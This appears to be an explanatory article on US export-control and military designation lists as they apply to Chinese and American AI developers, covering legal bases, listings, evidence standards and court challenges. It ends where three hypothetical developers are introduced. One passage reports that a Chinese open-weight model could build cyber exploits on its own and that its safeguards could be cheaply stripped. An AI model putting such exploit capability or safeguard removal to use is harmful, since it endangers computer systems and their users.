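# Government designation lists and AI developers: the Entity List, military-company lists and supply-chain-risk labels

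## What a designation list is, and which lists reach AI developers

A designation list is an official register of companies, institutes or people, with legal restrictions attached to every name on it. Adding a name is called a designation, or listing. The United States keeps several such lists, and since 2019 it has used them against companies that develop artificial intelligence, most of them Chinese. China also has an "unreliable entity list". Its commerce ministry added 11 American firms to that list in April 2025, barring them from trade with China and from new investment there. It later suspended the measures against some of them, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) gives the latest extension as two months from 10 November 2026.

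Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen AI models, is on one American list in its own name and on another through a subsidiary. The two listings impose different restrictions on different people. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon put the parent company, Alibaba Group Holding, on its list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Lawyers call this the 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defense law that requires it. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List.

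The 1260H listing restricts the Pentagon's purchasing. According to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or with a firm that such a company controls. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy, from any seller, goods or services that include those of a listed company. Components are exempt, so a contractor can still deliver a machine with a listed firm's part inside it. A further rule disqualifies contractors that share a lobbying firm with a listed company. Alibaba sued in June, saying that the Pentagon's findings "have no basis in fact or law". *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the lobbying rule in Alibaba's case on 26 October.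 The listing itself stands while the suit goes on, but it does not forbid private American companies to trade with Alibaba.

Because Apex is on the Entity List, anyone, American or foreign, who wants to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the list. BIS will presume that it should refuse any application. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department cited a significant risk that Apex and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users or might start to. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting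 risks* (Liang, 2026).

Liang traces Apex's ownership up to Alibaba Group Holding, but the Entity List entry covers Apex and not its parent. Listings also don't currently extend automatically from an owner to the companies it owns. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to extend them to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027.

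### Controls on names and controls on things

Governments can also restrict trade without naming anyone. An export rule may depend on the item (such as a chip above some level of performance), the country it is going to, or how the buyer will use it. A rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026, four days before it listed Apex, combines all three. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license to ship advanced computing items to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. They also need one if the items will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop firms from getting around the chip controls by renting the same computing power remotely in third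 countries. The rule covers any company that fits the description, including those BIS has not identified.

So advanced chips for Apex already needed a license before the listing. The listing extended that requirement to American goods, software and technology well beyond advanced chips, and it set in advance how BIS would treat any application.

Naming parties is appealing partly because it is precise. In September 2025 BIS listed two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one that runs the national time service and one that works on aerospace information, without listing the whole academy. BIS can also word each entry differently. Naming parties is also fast. The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and which includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote, though it needs a unanimous vote to remove them. The Export Control Reform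 Act of 2018, which authorizes the list, lets BIS skip the usual public notice and comment. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the rule that listed the two institutes and 30 other parties, took effect on 12 September 2025, four days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette.

A list of names is weak because another party can take the place of a named one. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, give the case of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name, and BIS amended the entry in 2022. Tenco then took another, seemingly unrelated name, and BIS amended the entry again in 2024. The list therefore needs constant updating. Koren and Spicher, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies,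 a Washington think tank, count an addition every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none between October 2025 and late June 2026, after a truce in the US-China trade war. These figures measure how often BIS added to the list, and are little evidence of how many diverted chips any entry stopped. But the argument that a list covers fewer and fewer of the relevant firms when it isn't updated seems hard to dispute.

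Commerce also does not routinely act as fast as the law allows. The main target of the November 2026 listings was Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of investigations into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Liang, citing US authorities, reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before Commerce acted.

BIS has some partial remedies for substitution. If several listed firms share a street address, or if BIS does not know who operates there, it can list the address without a company name, and the license requirement then applies to everyone who uses that address. It can also write to an individual exporter to require a license for sales to a firm it believes is a front for a listed one. The Affiliates Rule reached much further, to an estimated 20,000 additional companies in China alone, according to Koren and Spicher.

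### The lists that touch AI developers

Five American lists or labels matter for companies that build AI. They rest on different laws, and a company can be on one without being on the others.

| List or label | Legal basis | Who decides | Who is bound | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; part 744 of the export regulations | End-User Review Committee | Anyone, in any country, who handles items under US export rules | Supplying the listed party without a license |
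| Military End-User List | Section 744.21 of the same regulations | End-User Review Committee | The same | Supplying specified items without a license |
| 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021; later acts add the restrictions | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | The Pentagon and its contractors | Pentagon contracts with the listed company (from June 2026) and purchases of its products through others (from June 2027) |
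| Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Executive Order 13959 of 2020, as amended in 2021 | Secretary of the Treasury | US persons, including companies and funds | Buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Title 10, section 3252 of the US Code for the Pentagon; title 41, section 4713 for federal agencies in general | Head of the department or agency | Agencies and, where they so direct, their contractors | Using the supplier in the contracts and systems that the finding covers |

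The 1260H list has the largest share of well-known AI companies. It now includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which Fortune (2026) described as three of China's most prominent AI champions. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) also lists SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk, which are known for facial recognition. The Pentagon gives a line or two of grounds for each company, mostly ownership by or affiliation with Chinese state bodies. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and discriminating against Chinese businesses.

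A company's absence from this list is weak evidence that it has no military ties. The law covers only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, so it would not cover a Chinese developer with close military ties but no American business. In June the Pentagon removed ten firms because it found that they did not operate in the United States, even indirectly.

Being on one list can also affect how a company is treated under another. A 1260H designation does not itself prohibit exports, but Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) notes that BIS treated presence on an earlier Pentagon list as a "red flag", a sign that an exporter should check whether the customer is a military end user. Exporters must make this check themselves because the Military End-User List is not exhaustive, and a sale to an unlisted military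 end user can still break the rule. Congress has also required the President to report within two years on whether companies on the 1260H list qualify for the Treasury's list. WilmerHale says a Treasury listing would particularly hurt Alibaba and Baidu because their securities trade in the United States.

Of these designations, only the supply-chain-risk designation can apply to American developers. BIS may not put a US person on the Entity List, and the 1260H and Treasury lists concern Chinese companies. A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and in 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

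### How to read an Entity List entry

The vocabulary comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have civilian as well as military uses. An item is "subject to the EAR" if those rules cover it. They cover items inside the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign products made with American technology. They don't cover arms on the State Department's munitions list, which that department controls itself, or information already open to the public.

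A license requirement applies to whoever moves the item. It covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. A Malaysian dealer who wants to sell an American server to Apex in Singapore needs a BIS license, just as the manufacturer would. Each entry lists the items that need a license, and in the September 2025 rule BIS used the same wording for all 32 additions, "all items subject to the EAR". That includes ordinary goods, coded EAR99, that are not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items. BIS's *Entity List* gives the example of an EAR99 item that needs no license for most buyers in a country but does need one for the listed buyer.

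License exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a license, do not apply to a listed company unless its entry allows them. A license is also required whatever part the listed company plays in the deal. The law firm Kelley Drye (2020) lists the purchaser, the intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user. An order that a listed company pays for and has sent to an unlisted partner therefore needs a license too.

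The second column in each entry gives the review policy, which is how BIS will judge an application. For Chinese technology companies, this is usually a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Some parties face a flat policy of denial, as three Turkish firms did in September 2025 over shipments to Russia. Others get case-by-case review for certain goods. The aerospace institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, has a presumption of denial for nearly everything but case-by-case review for items that support US-backed work with land-imaging satellite data. When several policies apply to one sale, BIS refuses if any of them requires refusal.

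Foreign-made chips are hard to fit into this scheme, since a processor that a Taiwanese factory makes to a Chinese design is not an American product in any ordinary sense. BIS covers them with foreign-direct-product rules, and it applies the strictest of these to particular companies by adding a numbered footnote to their entries. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, carries footnote 1. Under that footnote, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a license if it meets two tests, even if it never enters the United States. First, it must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant outside the United States that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Second, it must fall within the BIS "end-user scope", which roughly means that the footnoted company has a part in the transaction or will use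 the item in its own products. Advanced chip factories around the world run on American machines and design software, so a footnote can stop a Chinese chip designer from using them.

Footnote 4 applies a similar rule to companies involved in supercomputing and AI chips. In September 2025 BIS applied it to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, saying that they take part in producing high-performance chips, including chips for AI. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* sets out terms that differ by footnote. Sellers to a footnote 1 company may still use license exceptions for the foreign-made items, and BIS reviews license applications case by case if the items are for telecoms below the 5G level. Footnote 3 concerns military buyers and procurement networks for Russia and Belarus, and footnote 5 concerns foreign-made equipment for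 manufacturing chips. An entry with no footnote covers a foreign-made chip only if another rule already makes that chip subject to the EAR.

### What a listing does not forbid

The Entity List, which newspapers call a blacklist, restricts what people may send to a company. It does not ban all dealings with the company, although many readers think it does. BIS states in its guidance that a listing does not prohibit buying from the listed party, but it advises buyers to be careful with American-origin goods, which may have reached the seller without the license they needed. An American firm can therefore pay a listed developer for a service or buy its hardware without breaking the Entity List rules, although other rules may stand in the way. A customer who sends the developer controlled software or technical drawings, however, is exporting and needs a license.

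Some entries are narrower than the September 2025 wording. According to BIS (2025), these require a license only for some or all items on the Commerce Control List and don't restrict trade in other items. A license application can still be approved under a presumption of denial.

The Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals" (SDNs) comes close to a total ban. It freezes a listed party's American assets and forbids US persons almost any transaction with that party. The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies prohibits only trading in securities, and its official title includes "Non-SDN" to mark the difference. The 1260H list is even less restrictive. Morrison Foerster describes it as imposing no sanctions by itself and prohibiting no commercial transactions. WilmerHale writes that in its early years it was only a "name and shame" tool. It still led American companies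 to consider cutting ties that they could legally keep.

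## Which AI developers have been put on the Entity List, and for what stated reasons

On 9 October 2019 BIS put four of China's best-known AI companies on the Entity List: SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which sold facial recognition, and iFlytek, which sold speech recognition. BIS accused them of helping the Chinese authorities repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It has since listed Zhipu AI, which builds large language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, citing military reasons for both.

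| Date | Parties | Ground that BIS stated | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, four other companies and 20 Xinjiang police bodies | Human rights abuses in Xinjiang | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for a few categories such as protective gear |
| 6 January 2025 | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Acquiring US items for China's military modernization; ties to weapons research | Presumption of denial |
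| 16 January 2025 | Zhipu AI and nine other companies | Advancing military modernization through AI research | Presumption of denial |
| 16 January 2025 | Sophgo, a chip designer, and 15 other companies | Chips that further weapons and surveillance; police customers; risk of diversion to Huawei | Presumption of denial, with footnote 4 |
| 25 March 2025 | BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology | Acquiring US items for military modernization; AI models and chips for defense | Presumption of denial, with footnote 4 |
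| 23 November 2026 | Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, and six other companies | Significant risk of diverting advanced chips | Presumption of denial |

BIS has also listed other AI-related entities, including 13 involved in developing AI that it added in October 2023, according to *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter. AI companies are a small share of the Chinese entities on US government lists. In *The Urge to Merge* (2024), the research firm Rhodium Group counted 1,412 Chinese entities on US sanctions and red-flag lists by July 2024, up from 263 in 2018.

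The stated grounds fall into three kinds: repression, military modernization and the diversion of chips. The kind determines what a company would have to stop doing to answer the accusation, but stopping does not automatically end the listing. The End-User Review Committee may add a party if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A company that stopped years ago can therefore still meet the test. None of the 2019 and 2025 notices includes an end date or instructions for getting off the list.

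A listing can also end for reasons that have little to do with the listed party's conduct. In the rule that added Zhipu, BIS removed three Indian nuclear organizations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. BIS had reviewed them under its removal procedure, but its published explanation was mostly about American aims, such as joint energy research with India, and did not mention anything the three had stopped doing.

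### Repression in Xinjiang

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers the region's public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it, a police college and eight companies. The other four companies are Xiamen Meiya Pico, Yixin and the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The committee found that the police bodies were engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. It tied all 28 entities to a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

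BIS gave this reason for the group as a whole. It did not publish what SenseTime or iFlytek had supplied, or to which bureau, and it did not accuse the companies of using American goods in Xinjiang. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that this appeared to be the first time BIS had used the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items under US export rules. BIS argued that reviewing exports to these companies in advance would help it keep American items out of such activities.

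A company listed on this ground would presumably have to stop selling to the Xinjiang police and supporting the systems it has already installed there. Of the three kinds of grounds for listing, this is probably the easiest for a developer to remove by its own decision, because BIS named the customers in the same rule and a facial-recognition company can exist without them. But a company could not tell from the notice which product or contract had counted against it, or whether BIS would consider leaving Xinjiang enough.

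In December 2021 the Treasury also put SenseTime on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which bars US persons from trading its securities. SenseTime would stay on that list even if the End-User Review Committee removed it from the Entity List, because different bodies run the two lists. It is now on the Pentagon's 1260H list as well.

### Military modernization

BIS published a single sentence of reasoning for listing Zhipu. The agency stated that ten companies, including Zhipu, advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (Federal Register, 2025). BIS did not name a military customer, contract or product, and it did not accuse Zhipu of acquiring American items.

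Zhipu replied that the decision ["lacked factual basis"] and would not substantially affect its business, as TechCentral reported.

That reply is hard to assess because BIS published no facts to check it against. Nearly two years later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyberspace force. The annex's accusation is more specific than the one in the notice.

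Read literally, the stated reason for listing Zhipu would stop applying only if the company stopped doing advanced AI research, which is its whole business, or stopped "integrating" it. BIS did not specify what the research was being integrated into. On a narrower reading, Zhipu would have to stop working with the armed forces, but even that would be difficult to prove. Under military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, research can reach the army without the developer selling it anything. Zhipu also releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including the army.

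BAAI's entry is more specific. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule dated 25 March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, and trying to acquire, American items to support military modernization. It added that they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". BAAI could in principle answer this by ending its defense work and related purchases while continuing its civilian research. But BIS did not identify the models, chips or purchases, so an outsider can't judge how much of the institute's work the accusation covers.

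The two institutions were among 80 entities that BIS added that day. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that 12 of the 80 had to do with AI and supercomputing for the Chinese military. Most of the 12 build hardware, including six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. BIS applied a flat policy of denial to the hardware companies and only a presumption of denial to BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom.

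BAAI criticized the decision and asked BIS to remove it from the list. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025), it called AI "a shared resource for humanity", comparable to electricity. Macao News' *US puts dozens more Chinese firms on its technology blacklist* reports that Bao Jianyun, a political economist at Renmin University of China, saw the round as a sign of American anxiety about China's technological gains and an escalation of efforts to contain them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would "not allow adversaries to exploit American technology" to strengthen their armies. These positions address different questions, since Bao objects to the American motive and could be right about it even if BAAI does work for the military.

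Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, trains large AI models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention AI in its reasons for listing it. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) includes the laboratory among seven institutes and companies, most of them in optics, and gives one set of reasons for all seven. BIS accused them of acquiring American items for military modernization and of ties to activities such as developing hypersonic weapons, modeling weapons damage with proprietary software and "otherwise supporting China's military-civil fusion efforts". It did not say which of the seven did which. The last accusation is the broadest, since military-civil fusion is national policy and a state-backed laboratory can hardly opt out of it.

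### Diversion of chips

Sophgo designs chips, and BIS's reasons do not describe it as an AI model developer, but its entry is relevant because it combines all three kinds of ground. In the companion rule to Zhipu's, also titled *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) and in force from 16 January, BIS wrote that Sophgo and the other companies contribute to advanced chips that further China's development of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance, and that they supply Chinese police customers and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei".

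Sophgo could drop its police customers and try to show that its chips no longer reach Huawei, but neither step would address the first accusation, which concerns the chips themselves. The strictest part of its entry is footnote 4, which extends the license requirement to certain foreign-made items. BIS based that footnote on Sophgo's role in developing the chips, not on the Huawei risk, so ending every risk of diversion would not remove the stated reason for it.

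BIS listed Apex and six other companies in November 2026 only on the diversion ground, citing a risk of diversion. Bot Mutiny's blog report on the rule, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), points out that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred. Alibaba's reply that Apex has never diverted restricted chips may be true without contradicting BIS, because the ground also covers what Apex might do.

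To get off the list, a company accused of diversion would have to stop passing chips to unauthorized users, but a company listed for the risk of diversion may not be doing this. It would have to convince the committee that its customers, owners and controls make diversion unlikely, and BIS published no standard for judging that. The surest way would be to stop handling advanced chips.

### Model safety in the notices

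The five notices from 2019 and 2025 do not mention model safety, how a developer tests its models or the risk of accidents. A few related words appear in other senses. The 2019 notice uses "safety" in a standard passage on the costs and benefits of regulation, which refers to "public health and safety effects". In the Zhipu notice, "tested" refers to India's nuclear weapons, and "safeguards" to international inspection of Indian nuclear plants. "Risk" refers to the chance that a party will act against American interests or, in Sophgo's case, that chips will reach Huawei.

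The law does not seem to explain this silence. The export regulations give five examples of activities contrary to US interests, but BIS describes them as illustrative, so the committee can rely on others. It could plausibly argue that releasing a model that helps people break into computer networks is contrary to national security.

The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American AI developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The committee adds that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few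 thousand dollars' worth of computing.

This is a safety concern in the ordinary sense, unrelated to the reason BIS gave in January 2025 for adding Zhipu to the Entity List. Zhipu could strengthen or abandon its safeguards without affecting the accusation about military modernization.

### Comparable developers that BIS has not listed

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax compete with Zhipu in large language models, but BIS has put neither on the Entity List. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model and had distilled American models, meaning that it had trained on their answers. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*. Whether or not the official was right, the accusation is more concrete than the one sentence about Zhipu, so the list does not seem to track conduct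 alone.

Senior US officials then warned that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, BIS had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation. Distillation would be a fourth kind of ground for listing, and a developer could remove it by changing how it trains its models.

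Ties to the state are another possible difference. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua, a leading state university, and its Entity List address is in a building next to BAAI's on the same Beijing street. MLex, a regulatory news service, interpreted Zhipu's listing as a result of its closeness to the Chinese government. Moonshot and MiniMax look more like founders' companies. The data firm WireScreen (2026) examined Chinese corporate filings and found unusually concentrated founder control at both, with Yang Zhilin holding 51.8 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company.

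This explanation fits Zhipu and BAAI, but DeepSeek is a problem for it. WireScreen puts the founder's economic interest in DeepSeek's Hangzhou company at 81.6 percent, higher than Yang's in Moonshot. Yet *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved DeepSeek for the Entity List and that the administration held the listing back to avoid friction with Beijing. Founder control evidently did not stop the panel from approving the listing.

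Timing seems to explain at least as much. BIS listed Zhipu in the last days of the Biden administration and BAAI two months into Trump's second term. Additions paused in October 2025, after the trade truce, and the White House did not accuse Moonshot until July 2026. A developer that drew Washington's attention in early 2025 was therefore much more likely to be listed than one that did so a year later. This is an inference from the dates, because BIS does not publish its reasons for leaving a company off. But it means that the absence of Moonshot and MiniMax is poor evidence that the committee examined them and found nothing.

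## How much evidence puts a company on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee can put a company on the Entity List with less evidence than a court would need to hold it liable, and it does not have to publish that evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much evidence supports BIS's one sentence about Zhipu.

Section 744.11 of the export regulations lets BIS list a party when there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the party has acted contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a "significant risk" of doing so. The belief must rest on "specific and articulable facts".

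### What the words require

"Reasonable cause to believe" describes how sure the committee has to be, but the regulations don't define it or give a percentage. It is generally understood to be a lower standard than the one in an ordinary civil suit, where a claimant must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much higher, though American courts avoid putting a number on it. The police stop offers a rough comparison. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Terry v. Ohio (1968), an American officer has needed "specific and articulable facts" to stop someone briefly in the street, which is less than the officer needs for an arrest. The export rules do not adopt that case law.

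"Specific and articulable facts" rules out a hunch, or a general belief that Chinese technology companies help the army. The committee must be able to state facts about the particular company, but those facts can come from any source. When Commerce proposed the test in 2007, a commenter who had worked on license applications in government complained that much intelligence was outdated or of poor quality, and wanted the committee to use only intelligence certified by the Director of National Intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the test in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008). It refused to limit the evidence by age, source or certification, and expected the committee to judge reliability case by case.

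The phrase "significant risk" probably lowers the bar furthest, because the committee can act on a forecast. Suppose the evidence points to a 30 percent chance that a company will pass restricted chips to an army. A civil court deciding whether the company would do so would say no. The committee only has to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the risk is significant, and a 30 percent risk presumably is. Under section 744.11, the risk can also come from circumstances outside the company's control, such as a government that keeps American officials from checking where exported goods ended up.

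The committee has the most freedom in deciding what is "contrary to" American interests. The conduct need not break any American law or involve American goods. In 2007, commenters worried about companies that obey their own countries' laws, and one wanted the committee to apply mainly international standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to write either idea into the test because the rule was meant to protect American interests.

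The regulation does give five examples:

- supporting people engaged in terrorism
- strengthening the armed forces of a government that the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism
- making, supplying or enabling conventional weapons in a way that harms US interests
- preventing an end-use check, in which officials verify who is using exported goods
- conduct that poses a risk of violating the export rules

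The example about strengthening armed forces covers only governments that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism. BIS noted in 2008 that China had never been designated, so the example does not cover ordinary work for the Chinese army. "Military modernization", the ground for listing Zhipu and BAAI, therefore has to fall under the weapons example or the general wording.

### How the committee votes

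The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any agency on the committee can propose a name by sending it to the chair. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to postpone. If each department has one vote, adding a name takes three votes, whether only the four permanent members vote or the Treasury joins them. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.

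Removing a company from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote, so the Energy Department alone could block a removal that the other departments want. Those departments can then escalate the decision to higher bodies, which do not need to be unanimous.

A company can meet the test and still not be listed. The regulation provides that BIS "may" add a party, and the administration held back DeepSeek's listing after an interagency panel had approved it.

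A company has no part in the decision to list it. In 2007, two commenters wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to notify companies and hear their side before listing them. BIS replied that a listed company could ask for removal afterwards, and could appeal if BIS refused a license for a sale to it. That appeal is possible only if a supplier has first applied for a license. Listings take effect almost at once. For the 32 additions of September 2025, BIS exempted only goods already on their way to port, which had about a month to arrive.

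BIS then publishes its reasons, in varying detail. In that September rule, BIS wrote that GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor had acquired American chipmaking equipment for two subsidiaries of SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, without the necessary license. It named both subsidiaries, so GMC could dispute the claim point by point. Of the four companies called NetForward, it wrote only that they posed a risk of evading export controls and diverting goods to listed parties. The notice on Megaspeed and Apex is about as brief. In July 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List*, BIS listed four companies for their "links" to a South African flying academy, itself on the list, and to the training of Chinese military forces, but did not describe those links.

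In 2007, one commenter suggested that BIS give the reason for each listing, using a Japanese trade ministry warning list as a model. BIS decided not to change the structure of the list.

BIS can also apply the same test without publishing anything. It may tell an individual exporter that sales to a certain party now need a license, either in writing or orally with written notice within two working days. The party might learn of this only when its supplier stops shipping.

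### Getting off the list

A listed company can request removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons and supporting information. The committee that listed it then votes on the same 30-day timetable, and removal requires a unanimous vote. The decision is final within the department. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. In practice, the company must convince the committee about its future conduct, often without knowing what is in the committee's file.

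The law firm Miller & Chevalier counts 143 additions from March to October 2025, one removal that November, and no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. These figures are little help in judging how many listings were mistaken, because they don't include the number of companies that asked for removal. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) attributes the November removal to a committee review and to commitments to improve export compliance. A company that trades in goods can make such commitments, but they would not address an accusation about research, such as the one against Zhipu.

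Even if a company has not asked for a review, the committee regularly goes through the whole list, every year according to BIS, and is supposed to check whether the grounds for each entry still apply.

### Why courts seldom intervene

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can then overturn the decision if it is arbitrary or, in some kinds of cases, if substantial evidence does not support it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it, including Entity List decisions, from this review. The company is left with "ultra vires" ("beyond the powers") review. It must show that Congress did not expressly rule out such review, that it has no other way to have the decision reviewed, and that the agency plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in a statute.

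Changji Esquel, a Xinjiang spinning mill owned by the Hong Kong clothing group Esquel, tested these limits. In July 2020 BIS listed the mill with ten other companies and accused it of using forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. Esquel denied this and sued a year later. On 31 July 2021 the committee decided to remove the mill, subject to conditions. But by the end of August, the trade publication Just Style reports, Esquel said it and the department had been unable to reach a resolution. The mill stayed on the list, and Esquel went back to court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have lifted the listing during the suit.

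Esquel argued first that Congress had not authorized listings over human rights. The act tells Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons under a policy about weapons, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. It mentions human rights only in a separate clause. Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. Another provision lets Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and he found no clear prohibition on listing human rights abusers.

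Esquel also argued that BIS had shown no "specific and articulable facts". In the lower court's decision, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al* (2021), Judge Walton found that the regulations do not specifically require BIS to disclose its facts to the listed company. Esquel complained that BIS had ignored its clean audits, but Walton held that the act barred him from considering this kind of objection. The appeals court agreed that it should not weigh the evidence. Katsas wrote that ultra vires review gives judges no occasion to "flyspeck" an agency's factual findings. He repeated an earlier court's description of such claims as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

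The committee must therefore meet the evidence standard, but a court will hardly ever check whether it did, so in practice the committee largely decides how strict the standard is.

The ruling denied a preliminary injunction and did not finally decide the case. Esquel had also brought a constitutional due process claim but did not rely on it in asking for the injunction, so the courts did not decide whether a listed company has a right to advance notice or to a summary of the evidence. Foreign companies with little presence in the United States generally have a weak claim to due process there, but one of the Esquel plaintiffs was an apparel company that may have had a stronger one. Katsas also doubted, without deciding, that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever count as ultra vires.

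Listed companies may also have some room to contest the government's reading of the statute. Katsas compared his test with the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and the Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024. The overruling probably helps listed companies only a little, because Katsas treated ultra vires review as harder on challengers than Chevron and relied on a separate tradition of deference in foreign affairs.

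Alibaba told Liang that it would "seek all legal avenues" over the Apex listing. It argues publicly that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, but the D.C. Circuit declined to judge that kind of factual dispute in Esquel's case. A claim that BIS broke the statute or denied Apex due process would at least avoid that obstacle.

### Three invented developers

The standard is easier to judge when the facts are known, so consider three imaginary companies.

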